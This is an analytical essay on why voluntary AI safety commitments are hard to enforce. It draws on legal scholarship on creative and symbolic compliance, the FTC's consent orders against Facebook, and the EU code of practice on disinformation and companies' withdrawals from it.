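# Enforcing voluntary AI commitments when firms can keep the wording and evade the purpose

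## Commitments, their wording and their purpose

Companies that develop artificial intelligence have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, secure them against theft, report what they find and, in some cases, hold a model back. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required the company to make. Some companies made them jointly, as at the White House in 2023. Many also publish their own safety framework, which explains how the company will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do if so. Whether anyone can enforce voluntary commitments is an open question.

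Voluntary AI commitments are hard to enforce partly because companies had no legal duty to make them, so an outsider often has no obvious court to go to. Most are also loosely worded, and a company that promises "adequate safeguards" decides for itself what is adequate. It can keep the letter of the promise (what the words literally require) while defeating its purpose (the result people wanted from it). Tax officials, accounting regulators and civil rights lawyers met this problem decades before AI companies existed, and most of the useful concepts come from their fields.

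### The parts of a commitment

A commitment has five parts: whom it binds, what they must do, what triggers the duty, what evidence shows that they did it, and what follows if they did not. Take an invented promise, "we will test every frontier model before release", where "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. It binds the company, the duty is to test, and the trigger is the coming release of a frontier model. The promise specifies no evidence, so anyone who wants to know whether the company kept it has to ask the company. It also sets no consequence for breaking it. A tax law covers both, with returns and audits as evidence and penalties as the consequence.

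The three parts that the promise does contain are looser than they look.

A commitment to "test" a model could mean six weeks in which outside specialists try to get it to help with a weapon, or an afternoon's run of automated questions. The company might also test an early version thoroughly, then train the model further and sell the later version untested.

"Frontier" is a comparison, so its meaning depends on which models the company compares. If a rival already sells a stronger model, the company can say its new model is not at the frontier. It can also call the new model an update of one it tested last year.

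"Release" could mean general sale to the public. A company would then not have released a model by offering a "preview" to selected customers, or by having its own staff use the model for months with access to internal systems.

A lawyer could defend every one of these readings on the words alone, and every one lets out an untested model.

### Rules, standards and the case for loose wording

The obvious repair is to write the promise more precisely. Legal scholars call this a choice between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what someone must do ("report within 15 days"), while a standard leaves that to later judgement ("take adequate safeguards"). Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice as a matter of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because their content must be worked out beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because people must predict how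 they apply to a planned action and courts must later apply them to what was done. The cost of creating a rule is incurred once, while the extra cost of using a standard is incurred each time, so rules suit conduct that recurs in much the same form, and standards suit conduct that is rare or new.

Kaplow also argued that when people can easily find out what a rule demands, they are more likely to follow it than to follow a standard that gets its content only after they have acted. He kept this separate from the question of detail, since a rule may be simple or complicated as long as its content is set in advance. However, a rule tends to catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct.

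To turn the invented promise into a rule, the company would have to specify the tests, their length and the models they cover before it knew what next year's models could do. The case for flexibility is strongest here. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote in February 2025 that lawmakers would have to anticipate harms that researchers have barely studied, using safety techniques that are still at an early stage. A bad rule can do lasting damage. His example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have stalled clean energy projects that an environmental law ought to help. On this view, voluntary practice gives legislators evidence that a measure works before they make it compulsory. For example, airlines first adopted safety practices through their industry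 associations, and federal regulators later built on them.

Wong observes in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that industry rules are usually quicker to develop than legislation and easier to adapt. In *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon*, Newton and Martha Minow argued in 2023 that self-regulation could draw on what the companies know, and that a deadlocked Congress was unlikely to produce anything better for social media.

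These writers all see drawbacks to flexibility. Wildeford points out that aviation had decades to turn habits into law, while AI systems change within a few years. He also doubts that there will always be a second try with AI. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but learning this way fails if the first disaster is large enough. Wong worries that when governments copy industry rules into law, they may copy the corporate priorities too.

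Self-regulation, in which an industry or company writes, interprets and polices its own rules, also upsets the cost comparison between rules and standards. Ordinarily, someone other than the regulated party decides what a legal standard means. When a company decides what its own promise means, it saves the expense of writing a rule and no court spends money applying the standard, but the public does not know what the promise means. Industries can reduce that uncertainty. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that licenses and audits American securities dealers, writes its own rules, but as Minow and Minow explain, a federal commission can review its disciplinary decisions and propose changes to its rules. No such body oversees a single AI company that interprets its own promise. Wong also notes that governments have defined words like "ethical", "fair" and "responsible"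 so poorly that industry gets to decide what they mean.

### Creative compliance

Precise wording does not solve these problems. The best evidence comes from Doreen McBarnet, a scholar of law and society who spent some 25 years interviewing lawyers, accountants, bankers and regulators, partly in joint work with Christopher Whelan that they published from 1991 on. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes four responses to a tax bill. People may pay willingly, pay while complaining, hide the money or, if they have enough resources, have lawyers restructure their affairs so that the wording of the law no longer covers them. McBarnet calls this last response creative compliance, which means satisfying the letter of an obligation in a way that defeats its purpose. It is attractive because it does not look like cheating. If a court rejects the scheme, its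 owner has lost a legal argument but usually escapes the stigma of fraud.

Her central example is the "orphan subsidiary". British company law in the 1980s required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' profits and debts in its accounts. The Companies Act 1985 made a company a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity or controlled the composition of its board. A firm with a risky venture to hide would set up a company with two classes of shares, take one class itself and give the other, of equal size, to its bank. Each side appointed half the directors, so the new company met neither test. But the parent's directors had twice as many votes as the bank's, so the parent won every board vote while keeping the debts off its books.

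When lawmakers close a gap in a rule, firms often find another nearby. Some British employers avoided national insurance contributions by paying bonuses in shares. When Parliament extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, employers switched to fine wine. Firms also design products to fit a more favourable category. According to *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), Chrysler gave its PT Cruiser a "footprint" that brought it under the American rules for light trucks instead of those for passenger cars. The same post mentions failed attempts, including the antenna system that the television service Aereo built to fit a gap in copyright law. McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, found similar behaviour among banks before the financial crisis. The 1988 Basel agreement on bank capital gave the most credit to the safest kind, such as equity,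 which a bank never has to repay. Within a year, banks could use preference shares that were permanent in legal form but redeemable after five years in practice. McBarnet concluded that definitions with clear thresholds are especially useful for this kind of avoidance.

An AI company could do the same. Suppose it replaced "frontier" with a number by promising to test any model trained with more than a stated amount of computation. It could stop training just below that amount, or train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

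Broad principles do somewhat better, though less than their supporters hoped. In 1989 Parliament replaced the definition of a subsidiary with a broad one based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded by setting up fifty-fifty joint ventures and claiming that neither partner had control. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which enforced British accounting rules from 1991, could reject accounts that followed every specific rule but failed to give a "true and fair view" of the business. McBarnet reported that by 2001 it had never done so. She attributed this caution to fear of losing in court and to complaints that broad powers were arbitrary and retrospective. Companies also kept asking for guidance, and each answer gave them a new rule to work around. She still preferred principles to rules, provided that regulators enforced them, but thought neither would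 work while businesses treated law as material to shape to their own ends. A standard that only its author interprets starts from a much weaker position, because the panel had statutory powers and the backing of a court.

Judging AI companies by the purpose of their commitments has two difficulties. *Constructing Compliance*, a study of tax avoidance, objects that distinguishing a rule's letter from its spirit presumes everyone agrees on what the rule really requires. People often disagree, and engineers can honestly differ on what "safe" means. An appeal to purpose can also serve the rule-breaker. Meers et al. (2023) found that some people who thought they had broken the strict wording of COVID-19 restrictions justified it as within the spirit of the law. A developer that skipped a promised test could similarly claim that its other precautions served the test's purpose. Purpose is therefore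 a usable standard mainly where the company, or the government that received the promise, put that purpose in writing at the time.

### Symbolic compliance

Creative compliance involves deliberately exploiting a promise's wording. A promise can also lose its purpose with much less scheming, through symbolic compliance, in which an organisation builds a visible procedure and outsiders accept it as proof of the result. In *Working Law*, Lauren Edelman (2016) studied how this happened to American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in very general terms, and employers responded with policies, training and grievance procedures, many of which did little for equality.

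In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin retells her account of how courts came to accept employers' grievance procedures as a defence against harassment complaints. Judges at first mentioned the procedures occasionally, then treated them as relevant but not decisive, and in two 1998 decisions the Supreme Court accepted them as a defence. Companies had in effect written the standard by which courts would judge them. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, a statistical analysis of federal opinions from the Act's first 35 years, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred fairness from such structures without examining them.

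Edelman's theory names three conditions that favour this drift: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and professionals who translate the law for companies. Promises about AI safety easily meet the first two, and plenty of lawyers and consultants are available to meet the third. The evidence comes from employment law, however, so it gives reason to suspect AI companies but proves nothing about any particular one. Some procedures do help. Dobbin grants that symbolic measures sometimes widen opportunity, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, leaves open when they work.

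### Seven methods

Companies have more ways to escape a promise than reading it cleverly. Seven methods recur, and the invented promise can illustrate each of them.

| Method | What the company does | Applied to "we will test every frontier model before release" |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the scope | Keeps the duty but shrinks the set of models, products, people or places that it covers | Defines "frontier" so that its new model falls just outside |
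| Choosing the reading | Picks the least demanding meaning that the words allow | Counts an afternoon of automated questions as a test |
| Rewriting the promise | Openly replaces the text with a weaker one | Publishes a new version: "we will test where appropriate" |
| Changing it silently | Makes a material change that its own account of the revision does not identify | Deletes "every" and describes the new version as a clarification |
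| Making it depend on rivals | Adds a condition that frees it if competitors do less | Adds "unless a competitor has released a similar model untested" |
| Opting out | Declines to sign, or withdraws from all or part of the promise | Signs the other clauses and leaves this one out |
| Passing a check of form only | Produces the document or procedure that a checker looks for, without the substance | Publishes a test report that had no bearing on the decision to release |

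The methods overlap. A company that interprets "release" as "general sale", for example, also narrows the commitment's scope. Some methods are easier to notice than others. Opting out is at least candid, because everyone knows where the company stands, but a silent change goes unnoticed unless someone kept the old version and compares the two.

Companies that revise their commitments, or make them conditional on what rivals do, are not always acting in bad faith. The argument for learning before legislating implies that companies will sometimes have good reasons to rewrite their promises. A new version should be judged by whether it serves the purpose as well as the old one did and whether the company admits what it changed. There is also a respectable argument for conditions about rivals. Wildeford describes the position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all the companies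 are careful, but a company that is careful alone may lose the market to one that is not. A joint agreement would be the natural answer, but it carries antitrust risks. Minow and Minow recall that when American broadcasters proposed in the early 1960s to cap advertisements per hour, the government forbade the plan as anticompetitive.

### Three senses of "enforce"

People who disagree about whether AI promises are enforceable often mean different things by "enforceable". In the strictest sense, it means that a court or regulator can compel the company to act or penalise it. This can happen even if no statute mentions the promise. Deception law, the part of consumer protection law that punishes materially misleading statements, can apply to a company that publicly promised one thing and did another. Wildeford describes a slower route through negligence law. Courts often judge whether a company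 took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do, so a precaution that began as a promise can become the standard of care for the whole industry, including firms that never promised it.

Authorities occasionally write the purpose into the obligation itself. After the energy company Enron collapsed, American prosecutors agreed to defer charges against several banks that had helped with its accounts. In return, according to McBarnet, the banks had to refuse deals that would give a misleading picture of a client's finances, even if the deals were not fraudulent.

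A second kind of enforcement works through contracts and lost business. A customer can write the developer's promise into the purchase contract, then claim damages or leave if the developer breaks it. A certifier can back a promise with its own money. The Good Housekeeping Institute in the United States, for example, refunds buyers if a product with its seal proves defective within two years. These remedies can be stronger than a small fine, but they protect only those who hold the contract or bought the product, which normally excludes people harmed by someone else's use of a model.

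Voluntary commitments most often rely on reputation, which is the weakest form of enforcement. A company that breaks its word risks public anger, which could lead to legislation, but this threat works only while people are paying attention. After employee protests in 2018, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In early 2025 it withdrew that promise, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford grants that the change may have been justified, but concludes that companies can abandon such commitments whenever they like with minimal immediate repercussions, and perhaps none if governments and the public do not hold them to account.

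## Facebook's privacy promises and the FTC orders

Bad publicity did not make Google keep its promise about weapons, but American law can punish a company for breaking its word. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, does this through deception law. Its case against Facebook, now called Meta, began with privacy promises, led to a $5 billion penalty and was still in court in November 2026.

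### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the false impression is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), Chopra, then one of the agency's five commissioners, quotes a version of this test that the FTC wrote for disguised advertisements and notes that the FTC does not have to prove bad intent.

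The test works best on definite promises. If a company says it will not share users' data with advertisers and then does so, the FTC can compare the statement with the conduct. It would have much more trouble proving that "we take adequate precautions" was false. Materiality is also harder to prove when a company makes a promise to a government and its customers never hear of it, as may happen with AI safety promises. A company that worries about deception law therefore has a reason to promise little or to keep its promises vague.

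A first offence usually costs the company little, because Congress attached civil penalties to breaches of FTC orders and of certain specific rules, but not to ordinary deception under Section 5. The agency therefore tends to begin with a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing. This sequence is somewhat fair, because "deceptive" is a general standard and the order specifies what it means for that company's business. If the company then breaches the order, the FTC can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which in 2019 could ask a court for up to $42,530 per violation.

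In 2019 Chopra could still list another option, asking a court to take away the gains from illegal conduct. The Supreme Court ended the FTC's use of its main power to do this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The order therefore matters more, because in many cases it is now most of what the agency can get for a company's first deception.

### The 2011 complaint and the 2012 order

By 2010 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, was telling Congress that Facebook changed its privacy settings so often that users could hardly control who saw their information. EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order* describes how the group kept campaigning until November 2011, when the FTC issued an eight-count complaint.

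The first count concerned a setting that let users limit their profile to "Only Friends". The FTC explained that apps used by those friends could still collect a user's birthday, home town, relationship status, photos and more. According to Chopra's summary of the complaint, Facebook had also made friends lists public after users had marked them private, and had said that apps received only the data they needed when they could reach nearly everything. The FTC also alleged that Facebook shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to, and that photos and videos remained accessible after Facebook told people who left the site that nobody could reach them.

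Facebook settled without a trial, and the FTC made the order final in August 2012 (FTC, 2012). The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before overriding their settings. Facebook also had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and, as Mondaq reported, obtain an outside privacy audit every two years for 20 years. The settlement included no fine.

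The assessments provided evidence of whether Facebook kept its promises, and the threat of penalties attached a consequence to breaking them. Voluntary commitments usually lack both. However, only some of the new duties were precise. A company can tell fairly easily whether it asked for consent, but the requirement for a "comprehensive" or "reasonable" privacy program left room for interpretation, and Facebook designed the program itself.

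### Cambridge Analytica and the assessors

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher, had offered a personality quiz as a Facebook app. People who took the quiz gave the app access to their own data and their friends' data, which Kogan passed on to the firm. Free Press' *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed* puts the number of people affected at up to 87 million. Most of them had never opened the quiz. App access to friends' data was the problem in the first count of the FTC's 2011 complaint, and the revelation came nearly six years after the order that was supposed to end it.

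Facebook found out about the transfer in 2015 and asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the data. According to Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission*, Facebook does not seem to have had a process for checking that the firm did. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had deceived the company and that Facebook had not breached the order.

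The FTC concluded otherwise. According to Chopra's account of the investigation, Facebook rearranged its privacy settings within months of the order in a way that hid how to opt out of sharing with outside apps. In 2014 Zuckerberg announced that apps would no longer receive data about users' friends, but developers already on the platform kept that access for at least another year, and some favoured ones kept it into 2018. Internal documents showed that Facebook tolerated excessive data collection by apps that spent more than a certain amount on advertising and cut off apps that spent less.

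Throughout this period the order required an outside assessor, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Such an assessor could report that the controls were working while data flowed to developers.

One reason is that the assessor had to determine under the order whether Facebook's practices met its requirements, and a central requirement was to have a reasonable privacy program. An assessor could do this by checking that Facebook had written procedures and followed them. If the procedures allowed an app to collect data about a user's friends, Facebook could follow them exactly while the user's "Only Friends" setting failed. Nobody had set a measure of the outcome, such as how many apps held data that users thought they had restricted.

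The assessor also depended on information from the company. In 2019 the FTC began requiring assessments to rest primarily on the assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, which suggests it thought earlier assessors had relied too heavily on what Facebook told them. Even investigators with legal powers had trouble getting complete information. Chopra describes Facebook giving inconsistent answers to the FTC's questions and resisting handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files.

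Finally, Facebook was PwC's client. Chopra warned that firms that monitor compliance often lack independence from the companies that pay them. An assessor that is too strict may lose the next contract, so even an honest one has an incentive to accept the company's procedures at face value. Edelman found that judges similarly accepted employers' grievance procedures at face value. Auditors of AI companies would face the same incentive as PwC if the companies chose and paid them.

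### The 2019 settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The FTC alleged new deceptions as well as breaches of the old order. For example, users had given Facebook their phone numbers to secure their accounts, and Facebook had used the numbers for advertising. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two.

*Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) explains the majority's reading of the new order. Facebook had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Zuckerberg could not remove with his votes alone. He and designated compliance officers had to certify every quarter that the privacy program complied with the order, and every year that the whole company complied. A false certificate could expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties. Facebook had to write a privacy review before launching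 or changing a product, and report within 30 days any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. The FTC also gained the power to approve and dismiss the assessor.

Chopra objected that almost all of these duties were paperwork. Facebook had to document the risks of a new product, but the order set no limit on acceptable risk. For example, if Facebook merged the data of its messaging services, it would have to describe its procedures for consent, "if any". He compared this to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide for themselves whether to install them. He also objected that the assessor still had no benchmark for an effective program and that the new committee could not veto anything.

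Chopra also objected to what Facebook received in return, which was a release from every breach of the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including breaches that the FTC had not discovered. The release also covered Zuckerberg and other executives, and Chopra noted that the majority cited no sworn testimony from any of them.

Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter would also have preferred to go to court. The Los Angeles Times (2019) quoted her as "skeptical" that the order would have "a meaningful disciplining effect" on Facebook.

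The majority replied that the dissenters should have compared the settlement with what a judge would probably grant, rather than with an ideal. In the largest consumer protection penalty the FTC had won at trial, against the satellite television company Dish Network, the court awarded $168 million out of a theoretical maximum of more than $727 billion. Simons and colleagues also doubted that any court would have ordered Facebook to change its board, because the FTC could not show that the old board structure was illegal. They defended the release as something Facebook had paid for, and pointed out that the FTC could still sue over deceptions unknown to it that did not breach the 2012 order. They thought that setting limits on data collection was Congress's job.

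The majority's argument about litigation is a strong explanation of why the FTC could get no more, but it doesn't show that what the FTC got was enough. Judging by the order's text, Chopra also seems right to criticize it as a set of procedures. The new order had some value because it made it harder for Facebook's leaders to claim ignorance, but it still let them decide how much privacy users would have.

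### Was breaking the order worth it?

The $5 billion penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and about 23 percent of its profit that year. Simons and colleagues called it an important deterrent and noted that it was more than 20 times the largest fine European regulators had imposed by then under their data protection law.

Whether a penalty deters a company depends on its size, the chance of having to pay it, and the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a company cares only about money, expects to gain *G* from a breach, and expects a penalty of *F* with probability *p*. The breach is profitable on average whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *F*. Nobody has published a reliable figure for Facebook's gain or for its chance of punishment as it looked in 2012, so the table below shows how large the gain had to be for the breach to be profitable. It assumes Facebook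 knew in advance that any penalty would be $5 billion, and it spreads the gain over the roughly six years from the order to the scandal.

| Chance of the penalty | Expected penalty | Gain per year at which the breach pays | Share of 2018 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $5 billion | $833 million | 3.8 percent |
| 50 percent | $2.5 billion | $417 million | 1.9 percent |
| 20 percent | $1 billion | $167 million | 0.8 percent |
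| 10 percent | $500 million | $83 million | 0.4 percent |

If Facebook thought it had an even chance of escaping the penalty, its breaches only had to earn an amount equal to about 2 percent of its 2018 profit each year to be worth the risk. The table leaves out some costs that would raise this threshold, such as lawyers, lost users and years of supervision under a stricter order. Delay lowers the threshold, because a company that can earn 10 percent a year on its money values a $5 billion bill due in six years at about $2.8 billion today.

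Chopra believed that the real gain was well above $5 billion, because access to friends' data attracted developers when Facebook was trying to build its mobile business. He gave no calculation, but he noted that the majority had cited no estimate of the gain either. His preferred model was the FTC's 2012 penalty against Google, which paid $22.5 million for a breach that had earned it an estimated $4 million at most. By the same arithmetic, a penalty 5.6 times the gain deters a company that sees more than about an 18 percent chance of paying it, while a penalty equal to the gain deters only a company certain to pay.

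In theory the law allowed a far larger penalty, up to about $3.7 trillion if a court had counted each of the 87 million affected users as one violation. But courts weigh good or bad faith, harm to the public, ability to pay, the benefits of the violation and the need to vindicate the FTC's authority, and the Dish case showed that they may set a penalty far below the maximum. A company planning a breach would look at the penalties that courts and settlements actually impose.

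MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked. This fits the view that the penalty was small, though it may only mean that investors had feared something worse.

Twitter accepted an FTC order in 2011 after failures of account security. In 2022 it paid $150 million, about 3 percent of its revenue the year before, because it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people gave for security. The penalty was smaller than Facebook's, but both companies broke a promise, received an order, and paid nothing until years later. For a first broken promise with no order in place, the federal penalty in the formula is usually zero, so even a small gain makes the breach profitable.

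### The attempt to tighten the order

The 2019 settlement took full effect in April 2020. In May 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 to start the process of revising it without the agreement of Facebook, by then called Meta. It proposed to bar the company from making money from the data of users under 18. The FTC relied on its statutory power to reopen its own orders when facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it.

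Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, who voted for the step, said that a change to an order must have a clear connection to the original order and to the violations since, and he questioned whether a ban on earning money from minors' data had one. MediaPost's *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data* reported that he also said the alleged misrepresentations about Messenger Kids, Meta's messaging app for children, had been resolved before the 2020 order. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a law firm's commentary, called the proposal extraordinary at a time when the agency was losing court cases about its powers.

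Meta challenged the proceeding in court. In March 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to halt it while the challenge continued, and described the dispute as the "third round" in a long exchange over consent orders (D.C. Circuit, 2024). At a hearing before the commissioners that November, Meta's lawyer argued that the statute did not let them rewrite the order as proposed, even if every allegation was true. In January 2025 the commissioners ruled that they had the power to modify consent orders.

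By April 2026 an appeals court had overturned the dismissal of Meta's challenge and sent the case back to the lower court. In response to Meta's next motion, the government argued that Meta had signed the settlement knowing that the law allowed the FTC to modify it, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). In November 2026, Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

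More than three years after the proposal, Meta was still fighting over who may change the order. The practices at issue have since changed. *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening* (Yuan and Swift, 2026) lists the use of minors' data to train AI among the things Meta might lose. A consent order has the force of law, but a company can defend its terms much as it would defend a contract, which makes the order slow to adapt to a new product.

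### The states' cases in 2026

American states, which enforce their own consumer protection laws, have won the largest recent sums. In August 2026 several news reports said that Meta would pay $17 billion, and some ranked this among privacy settlements, although its main subject was child safety. The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a payment of up to $17 billion over ten years. The settlement is separate from the FTC order.

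A federal judge approved the settlement the day it was announced, according to the law firm Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). The firm's summary says Meta is expected to pay about $12.2 billion, including about $459 million to settle state claims over Cambridge Analytica. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Its annual payments would be about 0.6 percent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

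The total rises to $17.1 billion only if conditions are met, including that other social media platforms take on comparable safety duties and payments. Some of the product rules work the same way. Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day unless a parent agrees to more, and the limit falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. These duties have a fixed minimum and become stricter if rivals join, unlike promises AI companies have made that weaken if a rival does less.

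The settlement also repeats the 2012 order's method by barring Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) explains that the states can now enforce this bar directly, without first proving a separate breach of consumer law. Trial evidence shows why such claims need checking. Instagram had promoted its "Take a Break" feature, but 1.8 percent of teenagers used it, according to an internal document. Facebook had hired PwC itself, but under the settlement Meta and a committee of the states choose the auditor together, and the auditor may take concerns straight to the attorneys general.

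New Mexico stayed out of the child safety settlement and also pursued Meta over privacy. In October 2026, a judge there ordered the company to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its data practices, including after Cambridge Analytica, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported. The sum may shrink on appeal. If it stands, it considerably strengthens deterrence, because even a one-in-five chance of a $25 billion penalty has an expected cost of $5 billion, equal to the FTC's 2019 penalty.

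## The European code on disinformation

American authorities tried to enforce Facebook's promises through orders and settlements that applied to that company alone, while the European Union began with promises that a whole industry drafted together and gave them legal weight seven years later. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted online platforms to act against disinformation, which it defined as verifiably false or misleading information that is spread for profit or to deceive the public and may cause public harm. It brought the companies together to write a code rather than proposing a law at that stage.

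### The 2018 code

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the code in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later, according to the European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022). The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2018) contained 15 commitments on where advertisements appear, political advertising, fake accounts and bots, tools for users, and access for researchers. It contained six more on reporting.

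The code's signatories promised "reasonable efforts towards devising approaches" to disclosing "issue-based advertising", meaning paid messages about subjects such as health or the economy. A company could keep that promise without disclosing a single advertisement. The preamble allowed "different approaches to accomplishing the spirit of the provisions", which left each company to interpret the purpose of its promises as well as the wording. Signatories accepted only the commitments that suited their services and could withdraw from any of them at any time. The free speech group ARTICLE 19 called many of the promises "the most minimal possible commitment" in *New Code of Practice on Disinformation fails to provide clear commitments*.

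The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credits the code's first year with real changes. Before the European Parliament elections of May 2019, the main platforms labelled political advertisements and put them in searchable public libraries for the first time in the EU. Facebook reported some 444,000 political advertisements, worth about €31.5 million, between March and September 2019.

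The Commission could not tell how well the code was working, partly because the signatories lacked shared definitions. They had promised to define "issue-based advertising", but only Facebook did. Definitions of "political advertising" also differed between platforms, which made the platforms' figures hard to compare.

Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but this was a worldwide total, so officials could learn very little from it about any European country. The Commission wanted indicators for each service, as well as structural indicators such as the share of people's news that comes from known sources of disinformation. It judged researchers' access to platform data "episodic and arbitrary".

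The code's signatories had promised to choose an independent organisation to review their self-assessments but never engaged one, which the Commission's staff called a breach. Even the weak arrangement at Facebook after 2012 had included an outside assessor. The code's only sanction was expulsion, which the signatories would have had to impose on a competitor.

The group of national media regulators that helped with the assessment recommended moving to co-regulation, in which a public authority approves industry rules and backs them with legal powers. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, in October 2022.

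### Choosing commitments, and leaving them

By then the signatories had rewritten the code, following the Commission's 2021 guidance. The June 2022 version had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures (Ó Fathaigh, 2024, *Latest reports under the Code of Practice on Disinformation*). Most measures required signatories to report specific information, often by country. For example, platforms had to report how many advertisements they removed under their disinformation policies in each member state, and how often advertisers won an appeal. These reporting requirements addressed much of the 2020 criticism.

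However, every signatory still chose its own duties by filing a "subscription document" that listed the measures it accepted for each service. The European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), which keeps the 2022 text almost unchanged, lets a signatory unsubscribe from measures that "cease to be relevant, pertinent and practicable". The signatory has to give reasons and discuss the change with a task force that the Commission chairs, but the task force cannot refuse it.

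Google relied on the wording of the code's exit clause when it dropped Commitment 31, on using fact-checkers' work. YouTube and Google Search had accepted the commitment in 2022 and dropped it in January 2025, together with every other fact-checking measure. *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025), by Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group that had signed the code, quotes Google's explanation. Google wrote that the commitment was not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" method for its services, a phrase from the exit clause. It also wrote that its existing measures were "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which is the DSA's test for how platforms must reduce risks. Google added that users had other ways to check facts, but did not name them.

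LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, justified leaving its fact-checking commitments by claiming that the measures were out of proportion to its risks. But according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, LinkedIn's own 2024 risk assessment had rated election misinformation and related risks as high and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its precautions. LinkedIn apparently wanted to keep working with fact-checkers without being committed to it. It also left Commitment 20, on tools that show where an image or video came from, arguing that it would have to "develop" the technology itself, although the code names an existing standard as a suitable choice.

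### The withdrawals of 2023 and 2025

Twitter withdrew from the whole code in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. To leave, it only had to notify the other signatories.

The companies that stayed in the code cut their commitments just before it gained legal status. The signatories asked for that status in October 2024, and under the code they could revise their commitments first. The Commission published the revised commitments on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International counted the measures that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had accepted across 11 services.

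| Subject of the measures | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Where advertisements appear | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Running and monitoring the code | 365 | 313 | −14% |
| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

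The group's later brief gives slightly different totals for some services but the same overall fall of 31 percent. That figure understates the retreat, because more than half of the surviving subscriptions concern the running of the code, such as filing reports and taking part in the task force. Excluding these, the number of subscriptions fell from 490 to 273, or by 44 percent.

Some withdrawals were easier to justify than others. TikTok and Google's advertising service each dropped 24 measures on political advertising, saying they did not allow such advertising. Google had announced that it would stop selling political advertisements in the EU, blaming the broad definitions in a new regulation. Democracy Reporting International replied that a company with a ban still has to decide what counts as political and should publish how well it enforces the ban. It had found political actors getting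 around TikTok's policy during elections in Romania.

Every platform also dropped Commitment 27, under which they were to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted data. The DSA already covered part of this commitment, because it requires very large platforms to give researchers access. But researchers had been preparing such a body since 2023, and after withdrawing, the platforms no longer promised to pay for it.

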